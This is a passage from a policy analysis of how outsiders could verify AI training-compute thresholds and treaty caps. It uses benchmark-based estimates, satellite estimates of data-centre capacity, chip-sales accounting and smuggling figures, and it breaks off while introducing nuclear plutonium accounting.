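|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
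| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B, alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, smallest model | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, middle model | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family, largest model | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

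The seven errors in the table average a factor of 2.2, which matches the overall figure Epoch AI reports, so that figure seems to come from these rows alone. These rows cover only six models because the largest Llama 3 appears twice.

The table also shows how well the method sorts models around 10^25 FLOP. It put five of the seven cases on the correct side. The two mistakes were Qwen-2.5 72B and the middle Llama 3 model, which are below the threshold but were estimated to be above it. The method worked for models well away from the threshold but failed for both models with true compute between half the threshold and the threshold. Two cases are too few to establish an error rate, but a regulator relying on this method would have sent letters to two developers that were not required to notify it.

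The test may also overstate the method's accuracy, because every model in it comes from a developer that disclosed enough for Epoch AI to know the compute, while the method is meant for developers that disclose little. If secretive developers train more efficiently than open ones, the method will overestimate their compute. DeepSeek-V2 shows how large the effect can be, since it scored as well as Epoch AI would expect from a model trained with 4.6 times as much compute.

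### Three models at different distances from the threshold

How confidently an outsider can classify a model depends on the error factor and on how far the estimate is from the threshold. On the same bell-curve assumption as before,

probability of being above the threshold = Φ( log10(estimate / threshold) / σ )

Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 times the threshold, and the base-10 logarithm of 2.1 is 0.32. With an error factor of 10, σ is 0.61, so the estimate is 0.53 standard deviations above the threshold and Φ is 0.70. The table gives the same calculation for three models and three error factors.

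| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 87% | 70% | 64% |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | 56% | 53% | 52% |

xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, had spoken publicly about the hardware and training time behind Grok-3, and Epoch AI labels its estimate high-precision. The classification hardly needs that precision. Grok-3's estimate is 46 times the threshold, so even the worst error factor in the table leaves little doubt.

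Epoch AI grades its estimate of GPT-4's training compute inconsistently. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP labels the estimate low-precision, while its documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate. The probability that GPT-4 exceeded 10^25 FLOP is 70% if low-precision means an error factor of 10, and 64% with the speculative grade's factor of 31.

Both figures are probably too cautious, because they leave out what people know about GPT-4 in particular. Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. One of the European Commission's worked examples puts the peak speed of an A100 at 300 × 10^12 operations a second. At 30% utilisation, 25,000 of them would pass 10^25 FLOP in 51 days, and training runs for leading models usually last two to four months. So if the chip count is right, GPT-4 was very probably above the threshold.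 A reliable fact about one model can therefore settle a case that an error factor for a whole class of estimates leaves open.

Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI, is harder to classify. Epoch AI estimated how much chip time Mistral bought by dividing the known training cost by the prices of Scaleway, a company that rents out chips. The resulting compute estimate is only 10% above the threshold. If Mistral paid 10% more per hour than Epoch AI assumed, or if its chips ran at 36% utilisation instead of 40%, the model would be at the threshold or just below it. Better documentation would barely help, since even with an error factor of 3, the probability that the model is above the threshold is only 56%. The true probability may be no higher than 50%, because smaller training runs outnumber larger ones and this calculation doesn't account for that.

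Mistral could probably settle the question in an afternoon from its internal records, but an outsider would have to know the price, the chips and the utilisation to within a few per cent.

### Reasoning models and the models of 2026

Epoch AI did not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. These models work through a problem at length before answering, which raises their scores without adding to their training compute. A curve fitted to ordinary models would therefore overestimate how much training compute they used.

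Epoch AI listed o1 and o3 as above the threshold without giving a figure for either. It reasoned that OpenAI had probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and that OpenAI had the hardware for a run of that size. It judged that the smaller versions, such as o3-mini, were likely to be below the threshold. This kind of indirect argument can support a classification when a model is far from the threshold, but it does not produce an estimate to compare with an alarm line or any other threshold.

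It also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro, because Google released that model later than the ones used to fit the curves. Algorithms had improved in the meantime, so its scores would have suggested more compute than it used. By 2026 both problems affect most of the leading models, because they are newer still and most of them reason before answering, so the method that Epoch AI tested no longer applies to the models that regulators care about most.

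Estimates for the models of 2026 are therefore scarce, and in September the largest run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, a model from 2025. The most useful recent figure comes from Anthropic, which disclosed with its perplexity results in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. In a reply, forum user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that because the disclosure covers only "most" models, Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

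The disclosure gives only an upper limit, with no range of uncertainty and no figures for individual models. The limit is ten times the European threshold, so it does not establish that a given Claude model is above 10^25 FLOP. Raising the threshold might not make it easier to tell which models exceed it. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP so that the Commission could concentrate on fewer models. If several Claude models used slightly less than that, they would fall just below the new threshold, in the region where the benchmark method failed its test.

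### What a developer and an outsider could each detect

A developer that meets the Commission's margin knows its compute far more precisely than any outsider does. The next table converts the three error factors into FLOP at the European threshold. The alarm line is set so that a model exactly at the threshold causes a false alarm 5% of the time. The developer's figures assume that it reports honestly.

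| Source of the estimate | Alarm line (FLOP) | Run caught with 95% probability (FLOP) | Chance of catching 1.5 × 10^25 | Chance of catching 5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, 30% margin (k = 1.3) | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 82% | over 99% |
| Outsider, k = 3 | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 15% | 78% |
| Outsider, k = 10 | 10^26 | 10^27 | 9% | 31% |

With these alarm lines, a monitor could confidently accuse the developers of only three or four of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. Among the nine high-precision estimates, only those for Grok-3, Llama 3.1 405B and the unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth are above 3 × 10^25, and Grok-2 is exactly on that line. None of the low-precision estimates reaches 10^26, and neither of the two speculative estimates with a figure is close to 3.1 × 10^26, the line set by their error factor. All four models belong to Meta and xAI, which had published or talked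 about how they trained them. The monitor could not confidently accuse OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which had disclosed less.

An outsider might instead try to catch a developer that reports a false figure. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP but reported 9 × 10^24, less than a third of the true figure. An outsider with an error factor of 3 would object only if its own estimate exceeded 2.7 × 10^25, to keep the risk of wrongly contradicting an honest report at 5%. It would catch this false report 56% of the time, or 22% of the time if its error factor were 10.

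If a developer's hardware-based and parameter-based estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, Erben and colleagues would treat the gap as evidence of a breach. They acknowledge that a developer could falsify both estimates consistently, and that only access to the hardware would expose this. They also propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. That check would catch some false reports, but it would also flag models from honest developers with better algorithms, such as DeepSeek-V2.

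### Why a notification duty can tolerate these errors

A defender of the AI Act can reply that 95% certainty is the wrong standard for a duty to notify, because the Commission can query a developer without proving anything first. Suppose it queried the developer of every model with an outside estimate above 10^25 FLOP. With an error factor of 3, it would query 85% of models at twice the threshold. It would also query 15% of models at half the threshold, or 31% if the error factor were 10. Developers below the threshold would have to show their calculations, which is a nuisance but does them little harm.

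Missed models also matter less, because the Commission can classify a model on its capabilities whatever its compute. For this reason, Erben and colleagues conclude that sorting by threshold "does not need to be perfect". On that view, Epoch AI's list is already good enough, because the Commission can use it to decide which models to ask about and then rely on the developers' own records to establish their compute.

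The reply is convincing for the AI Act, but it relies on powers that a treaty monitor may not have. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and fine one that fails to notify. A government that suspects a foreign laboratory has neither power unless a treaty provides it. The accused state could deny the charge and refuse to open its records, and even an innocent state might refuse, to protect military or commercial secrets. The original estimate, with all its error, would then be the only evidence.

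Developers would also have more reason to deceive a treaty monitor than to deceive the Commission. A developer that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP takes on paperwork and safety duties but can still sell the model. Under a ban at the same level, it would lose the model altogether, so it would gain much more by hiding the training run or publishing misleading details about it. Epoch AI's estimates rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose, and its errors so far come from a period when those companies had little to gain by lying.

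## A cap of 10^27 FLOP checked from the size of data centres

A developer would find it harder to disguise the data centre where it trained a model than to publish false figures about the model. The largest AI data centres can draw as much electricity as a large city. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, and rows of cooling equipment outside the building remove it. Satellites can photograph this equipment, so an outsider could estimate how many chips an actor has and how much training those chips could do.

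The cap of 10^27 FLOP in *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* should be easier to check from the size of data centres than any lower cap, because a violator needs more hardware to break it.

### From cooling units to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for its database of AI data centres, explains how analysts estimate cooling capacity from high-resolution images. They identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts the number and size of the fans into megawatts of cooling. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates its cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's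 standard conversion.

Epoch AI then uses the cooling capacity to estimate IT power, the power capacity available to the computing equipment. Power supplies and lighting also give off heat, so it divides the cooling capacity by an overhead factor. It assumes that a whole facility needs 1.2 times its IT power if a large cloud company runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. The cooling overhead is between 1 and the facility's multiplier, which puts the Omaha building's IT power between about 175 and 210 MW.

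Permits and power connections provide separate evidence of a site's power capacity. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, which lists the generators' number and size. Companies often install enough generators to carry the whole site at its peak, so their total capacity can indicate peak demand, though this is becoming less reliable at the largest AI sites. Substations can also indicate capacity. At Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, the local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one planned substation. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* estimated that another substation of similar size could also supply about 150 MW, which agreed with the utility's later announcement.

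Epoch AI estimates the number of chips at a site by dividing its IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the power for servers and networking. This requires knowing the type of chip, which satellite images can't show. If the owner hasn't disclosed it, Epoch AI assumes that the site holds whatever chips the company was buying a few months earlier. The chip type greatly affects the estimate, as Epoch AI's figures for four of the largest sites and for one of China's largest show.

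| Site | IT power (MW) | Computing power (H100e) | Kilowatts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 2.10 |

New Carlisle has the most power but only the third-largest computing capacity, because it runs Amazon's own chips. Abilene has 2.6 times as much computing capacity per megawatt as Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei uses its own, less efficient chips.

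Horinger is the most relevant example for a treaty because the owner would give a foreign monitor little help. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted the cooling units on four buildings and estimated a capacity of 286 MW. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database entry for the site, multiplies capacity by about 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the surrounding district. That leaves about 217 MW, of which 170 MW belongs to the three buildings already running. Cottier and Bye use Huawei's chip sales and a four-month lag between sale and use to infer about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100, and the total is 81,000 H100e.

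### How accurate the site estimates are

The weakest physical step is estimating megawatts from fans. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice Epoch AI's estimate, depending on how hard the owner runs the equipment. The errors seem smaller in practice. Epoch AI's estimates were nearly perfect for the two sites it found with a known cooling capacity. At sites with some other figure for comparison, such as a power estimate based on a chip count, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

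These checks are less independent than they look. The largest errors were originally bigger, and Epoch AI reduced them by tuning the model to the same reference data. Its overall claim is more modest: according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. On the same bell curve as before, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, so the error factor is

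k = 1.4^(1.645 / 1.28) ≈ 1.5

That is far better than the factors of 10 and 31 that apply to most closed models. Comparisons with company disclosures are broadly consistent with it. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI collected six figures for the power of each building, some reported directly and others from its own models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. For Colossus, calculations from cooling equipment gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, against a published 300 MW. The Federation of American Scientists treats this as agreement, and the published figure does fall within the range, but a range that wide would include most figures a company might publish.

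The stated error also leaves out some mistakes that a bell curve fits poorly. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. The cooling model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside, although a single one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

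The error factor of 1.5 applies to power, and the error in chip counts can be larger. Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e for Horinger, an error factor of about 2. Estimates of Chinese sites can also change considerably between publications. In mid-2026 a table by Epoch AI put Alibaba's Zhangbei site at 130,000 H100e. But in November, Cottier and Bye named only two other Chinese sites, neither of them Zhangbei, as likely to match Horinger's 81,000. Both statements can be right only if Epoch AI had cut its estimate for Zhangbei by more than a third in the meantime.

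### The ceiling on training

Once a monitor has a chip count, it can calculate how long the site would need to reach the cap. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100e, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and achieves 40% utilisation:

10^27 / (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days.

The peak speed used here is for 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI defines its H100-equivalents by the 8-bit speed, 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second, because it believes most leading training runs now use 8-bit numbers. At that speed the same site would need only 146 days.

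This calculation can prove that an actor did not break the cap, if its chips could not have performed 10^27 operations in the time available. The monitor needs no information about the model and no cooperation from the developer, but has to assume that the actor used every chip efficiently and trained for as long as possible. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, about 32,000 H100e could reach the cap in a year. With an error factor of 2 in the chip count, the monitor could be 95% confident that the actor had too few chips only if its estimate was below 16,000 H100e.

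Very few actors of interest are that small. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, about 25 sites had passed 100,000 H100e by early June. A breach of the cap is hard to rule out even at Horinger, which has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The table below gives the time Horinger would need to reach 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

| Horinger's true capacity | Days to 10^27 FLOP, 16-bit | Days to 10^27 FLOP, 8-bit |
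|---|---|---|
| 36,000 H100e (low end) | 804 | 406 |
| 81,000 H100e (central estimate) | 357 | 180 |
| 141,000 H100e (high end) | 205 | 104 |

If training runs never lasted longer than four months, Horinger would stay below the cap on the central estimate and could exceed it only on the high estimate with 8-bit arithmetic. Leading developers usually train for four months at most, but they are racing one another. A developer secretly breaking a treaty while its rivals were held back could let a run go on for a year.

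The same calculation cannot prove that a company broke the cap. By early June 2026, six sites in Epoch AI's table had enough chips to reach 10^27 FLOP within 90 days in 16-bit arithmetic. Colossus 2 could now do it in 26 days. A monitor that treated capacity as a violation would have accused the owners of all six, although the largest training run known three months later was only half the cap. Outsiders cannot see most of what these chips do. The chips may be running models for customers, running small experiments or training several models at once, and the contracts under which one company uses another's data centre are often secret. Epoch AI lists three users of Colossus 2: its owner SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

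### Training across several sites

So far the ceiling has applied to a single site, but a treaty would cap a training run, which a developer can spread over several sites. Epoch AI's table lists 13 Google sites that were running by early June 2026. The largest, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000 H100e and would have needed 93 days to reach the cap in 16-bit arithmetic. A monitor that checked each site separately against a 90-day run would therefore have cleared all 13. Together the sites had about 1.7 million H100e, enough to reach the cap in 17 days.

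In practice, distance slows training because the chips have to exchange results constantly, so several sites can't train as efficiently as one site of the same total size. But this penalty is shrinking. *Data Centers 2026*, a survey by the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, describes training across multiple buildings and campuses as a growing focus. Koopmanschap and Barten list low-bandwidth training methods among the trends that will make any given threshold harder to enforce.

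The monitor therefore has to apply the ceiling to all the chips an actor owns or rents anywhere. A wrong assumption about Google's own chips would bias all 13 estimates in such a total. Missing sites are a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Adding up an actor's known sites gives only the minimum capacity it could have, but a ceiling requires the maximum.

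Outsiders disagree far more about national totals than about single buildings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own estimate, which adds up the capacity of more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24 GW. To get from known sites to an upper limit on the national total, a monitor would need either to search for unknown sites or to count the chips that manufacturers have sold.

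### How the error grows between the site and the run

If the monitor has reason to think that a particular site has trained a very large model, perhaps because the site's owner has just released one, it could go beyond the ceiling and estimate the compute used in the training run. Each further step adds uncertainty. The factors below each represent a 90% range, and all are illustrative except Epoch AI's figure for power.

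| Quantity | Error factor | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the site | 1.5 | Epoch AI's stated error in IT power |
| Share of the site used | 2 | From a quarter of the site to all of it |
| Length of the run | 1.5 | 60 to 135 days |
| Utilisation | 1.3 | 31% to 52% |
| Number format | 1.4 | 16-bit to 8-bit, measured from the midpoint |

If the errors are independent, their logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

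ln k = √[(ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.4)²] ≈ 1.0

The combined error factor is about 2.7, or 3.1 if the capacity is as uncertain as Horinger's. This is about as good as the best of Epoch AI's three grades for models, and the estimate requires nothing from the developer.

The estimate is still not accurate enough to support an accusation. If a monitor set its alarm threshold at 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, it would catch about 30% of runs at twice the cap and would reliably catch only those above 7 × 10^27. For example, suppose a run used half of Colossus 2, the world's most powerful AI data centre, for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Taking a value halfway between those for the two number formats, the estimate is 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, with a 90% range from 0.9 to 6.5 × 10^27. The run would not set off the alarm, because the estimate is below the threshold.

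Sharper images would help little, because knowing the site's capacity exactly would lower the combined factor only from 2.7 to about 2.5. Knowing what share of the site the developer had used would lower it to about 2. That share depends on schedules and contracts, and a monitor could badly misjudge it even if nobody were hiding anything. According to Data Center Richness, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, exceed 1 GW but that only about half of that is used for AI.

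Assuming that the errors are independent is also optimistic when the developer is trying to deceive. A violator that used the whole site, trained for longer than usual, chose 8-bit arithmetic and tuned its software carefully would push every error in the same direction. If all five quantities were at the unfavourable ends of their ranges, the estimate would be about eight times too low. A more basic problem is that the calculation assumes a training run took place. If a site spent the year serving customers, the correct estimate is zero, but the formula cannot give that result.

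### What satellite images can settle

Researchers disagree about how useful satellite images are, even for sites at known locations. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI policy, argued that images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their case, it is hard to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from an image. In its report, the Federation counters that images can still verify what companies say about construction and support broad estimates of capacity.

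Its main evidence is a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a site with 20 halls of 5 MW each, which would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. A free satellite image from the day before the announcement shows disturbed ground within a marked perimeter. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. However, an image taken less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The report acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but by August the company had moved the end of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better than its original date.

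The Ajman study shows that an outsider with mostly free images can catch a company exaggerating its progress. It doesn't answer Heim and Pilz, because it doesn't cover chips. The planned capacity of 100 MW came from Khazna's announcement, and the study didn't check it against any image. The Federation's report concedes most of Heim and Pilz's point by recommending images for checking construction "rather than for measuring compute or internal activities". The two sides differ mainly over whether a rough estimate of power is worth having. It clearly is for a ceiling, and Epoch AI's results since 2024 suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power. They still seem to be right about the type of chip and its use, which matter most for a cap on training.

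Satellite images can also show that a data centre is running, but not for how long. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for coloured ghost images around the fans, which appear when the blades move while the satellite is recording one colour after another. The published timeline for Horinger has no entry between June 2025 and March 2026, a gap long enough for a 90-day run to begin and end unobserved. Thermal images might eventually narrow such gaps. SatVu (2025), a company that sells them, has published one that it says reveals activity inside a large data centre in Texas. However, heat looks the same whatever the chips are calculating, and this site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company.

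Images work best when a rule limits something that stands outdoors. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35, a direct count that needed no error factor. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from that October shows 12.

### Checking the caps on speed instead

The speed caps in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s, are much more closely tied to what can be seen from outside a data centre. Read as peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic, they correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100e. A monitor can check them by knowing the site's capacity, without the details of any run.

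With an error factor of 2 in the chip count, the monitor would set its alarm line at 200,000 H100e for the higher of the two speed caps, and would reliably catch sites of 400,000 or more. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database are all above 600,000. Colossus 2 is at about 11 times the higher cap and 110 times the lower, so it would be in breach under any reasonable reading of the evidence. Site estimates are accurate enough to show that a site of this size exceeds either speed cap, even though they cannot show whether anyone has trained a model above 10^27 FLOP.

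A treaty would have to settle some definitions before data centre size could be used to check a speed cap. It would have to specify the arithmetic precision, because the higher cap of 10^20 FLOP/s falls to about 50,000 H100e in 8-bit arithmetic. It would also have to define a single system, because Epoch AI groups buildings up to about 10 km apart into one data centre whether or not a network connects them, and an owner could claim that its buildings were separate. A developer could also split its chips among many sites, each below the limit. The cap on total compute would still be needed alongside a speed cap. A site exactly at the 10^20 limit could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days at 40% utilisation, so the monitor would have to watch compliant sites for unusually long training runs.

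## Counting the world's AI chips by the standard used for plutonium

An owner can hide chips from a survey of data centres by splitting them among many small buildings, but a manufacturer must still have made and sold them. A monitor could therefore estimate how many AI chips manufacturers have sold, subtract the number that owners have declared, and treat the remainder as possibly hidden. Nuclear inspectors do much the same with plutonium, and they have published figures for how accurate this kind of accounting should be.

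Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 the main chip designers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, roughly half of that total in 2025 alone. The larger the error in this estimate, the larger the secret stock that could go unnoticed.

### From company accounts to chip counts

Nvidia, the largest seller, does not regularly publish how many chips it sells, but it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's revenue from AI computing equipment, about $264 billion between February 2022 and October 2025. It uses the company's comments to investors to divide this revenue among chip models, and then applies a simple formula to each model:

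chips sold ≈ revenue from the model / average price

In 2024, press reports put the price of an H100 anywhere between $20,000 and $40,000. Some buyers also get their chips inside complete Nvidia servers, which raises the revenue per chip. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion in revenue to Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and the similar H200) sold outside China. That is 4.2 million chips at an average of $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

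Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and until recently kept them all, so there is no sales revenue to divide by a price per chip. But it buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that handles the detailed design and orders the manufacturing. Epoch AI takes Broadcom's reported revenue from AI chips, subtracts networking products and sales to other customers, and estimates that about $7–7.5 billion came from Google in 2024 and about $12 billion in 2025. To estimate the price of each TPU, it adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then adds Broadcom's profit margin. A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%, so assuming the higher margin lowers the estimated number of chips by about 30%. For the latest TPU in its data, Epoch AI used a price of $12,000, while one semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000.

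Amazon also makes chips for its own data centres. Epoch AI first estimated how many from two large sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, but now relies mainly on a statement by Amazon. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates.

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, shows how much company accounts can help. According to its annual report, it made 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436. Epoch AI excludes small chips for other uses and gets about 110,000 AI chips. The remaining doubt is mostly about their speed. Epoch AI counts each one as 0.26 of an H100, based on a reported 8-bit speed. Other reports give a 16-bit speed that would imply about 0.35 if the chip runs twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, as is usual.

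Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database have 90% intervals that extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 25%. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

### Three comparisons, one of them blind

Nvidia and Amazon have each stated how many of certain chips they had shipped or installed, which allows a direct test.

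| Chip | Epoch AI's estimate | Maker's figure | Error | Did Epoch AI know the maker's figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | 7.5% too high | Yes, and it raised some prices partly because of it |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low | Yes, but it left the gap unresolved |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 79% too high | No |

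Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave both Nvidia figures in late 2025. He also said that the 4 million Hopper chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's figure for Hopper revenue was higher, and dividing it by that price would have given 5 million chips, a quarter more than Huang's count. Epoch AI raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025, citing Huang's statement and possible server revenue. The close match for Hopper is therefore weak evidence that the method works.

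The Blackwell comparison is more informative, because Epoch AI knew Huang's figure and still published a lower one. The two Nvidia estimates total 6.84 million chips, only 2% below the stated 7 million. Epoch AI's estimate is above the stated figure for the older generation and below it for Blackwell, as would happen if it had assigned too much revenue to the older chips. But a Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100s, so the gap in computing power is about 7%, or some 850,000 H100e. The stated figures are also round numbers. If "4 million" means 3.5 to 4.5 million, nobody can use it to check an estimate to within a few per cent.

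Only the Trainium2 comparison was blind, because Epoch AI published its estimate of 2.5 million chips in early January 2026, before Amazon announced on 5 February that over 1.4 million had "landed". With an error factor of 1.5, a miss that large should happen about one time in fifty. One miss can't show that the intervals are too narrow in general, and Epoch AI had unusually poor evidence in this case. It had estimated about a million chips at the two known sites and then had to guess their share of Amazon's total. The error was still more than 700,000 H100e, and it was discovered only because Amazon chose to publish a figure.

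Epoch AI also checks its chip estimates against the supply of components. Nearly all leading AI chips need advanced silicon wafers, a special kind of packaging and stacks of fast memory, which only a few companies supply. If the estimated chips needed more of these parts than the suppliers could make, the chip count would have to be too high. For 2025, Epoch AI finds almost no chance that the chips of the four main designers needed more packaging than existed, and about a 5% chance that they needed more memory. This rules out a gross overcount but shows little else, because the supply figures are also estimates. For the most advanced wafers, Epoch AI's figures were 4–13% higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis in each quarter of 2025.

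### Chips without accounts

Errors grow quickly when no company publishes useful accounts. For Huawei's production in 2025, Epoch AI compared figures from SemiAnalysis, the investment firm Bernstein, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department.

| Source | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 | not given |
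| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI's choice | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | about 800,000 |

The highest total is four times the lowest. Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China, which would exclude those Huawei made with silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Epoch favored SemiAnalysis's estimate, which is far more detailed, and concluded that Huawei made 530,000 H100e in 2025, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

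That interval looks too narrow. It is tighter than Epoch AI's typical interval for companies that do publish accounts, and it excludes Bernstein's figures, which convert to about 390,000 H100e. The interval seems to cover the uncertainty that remains if SemiAnalysis is roughly right, but leaves out most of the chance that SemiAnalysis is not.

Smuggled chips are even harder to count, because everyone involved tries not to leave records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, an error factor of about 2.3. At the top of that range, smuggling would have supplied most of China's AI computing power.

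The estimate combines two approaches. On the export side, Epoch AI added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, nearly 300,000 H100e. It reduced this figure to account for false or unproven allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25% based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers in the grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. The first approach gives a median of 530,000 H100e and the second 700,000.

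Other estimates overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work into 2025 and got a total of 452,000 H100e. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about sellers.

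Direct evidence covers only a fraction of these totals. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade through public records, documented at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought over about half a year. Scaling such figures up to a national total requires guessing how many chips left no record.

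### How nuclear inspectors look for missing plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its accounting starts with the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary gives this amount as 8 kg for plutonium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that amount from a plant, however much plutonium the plant handles.

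At the end of each accounting period, usually about a year, the operator measures everything on site and calculates the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

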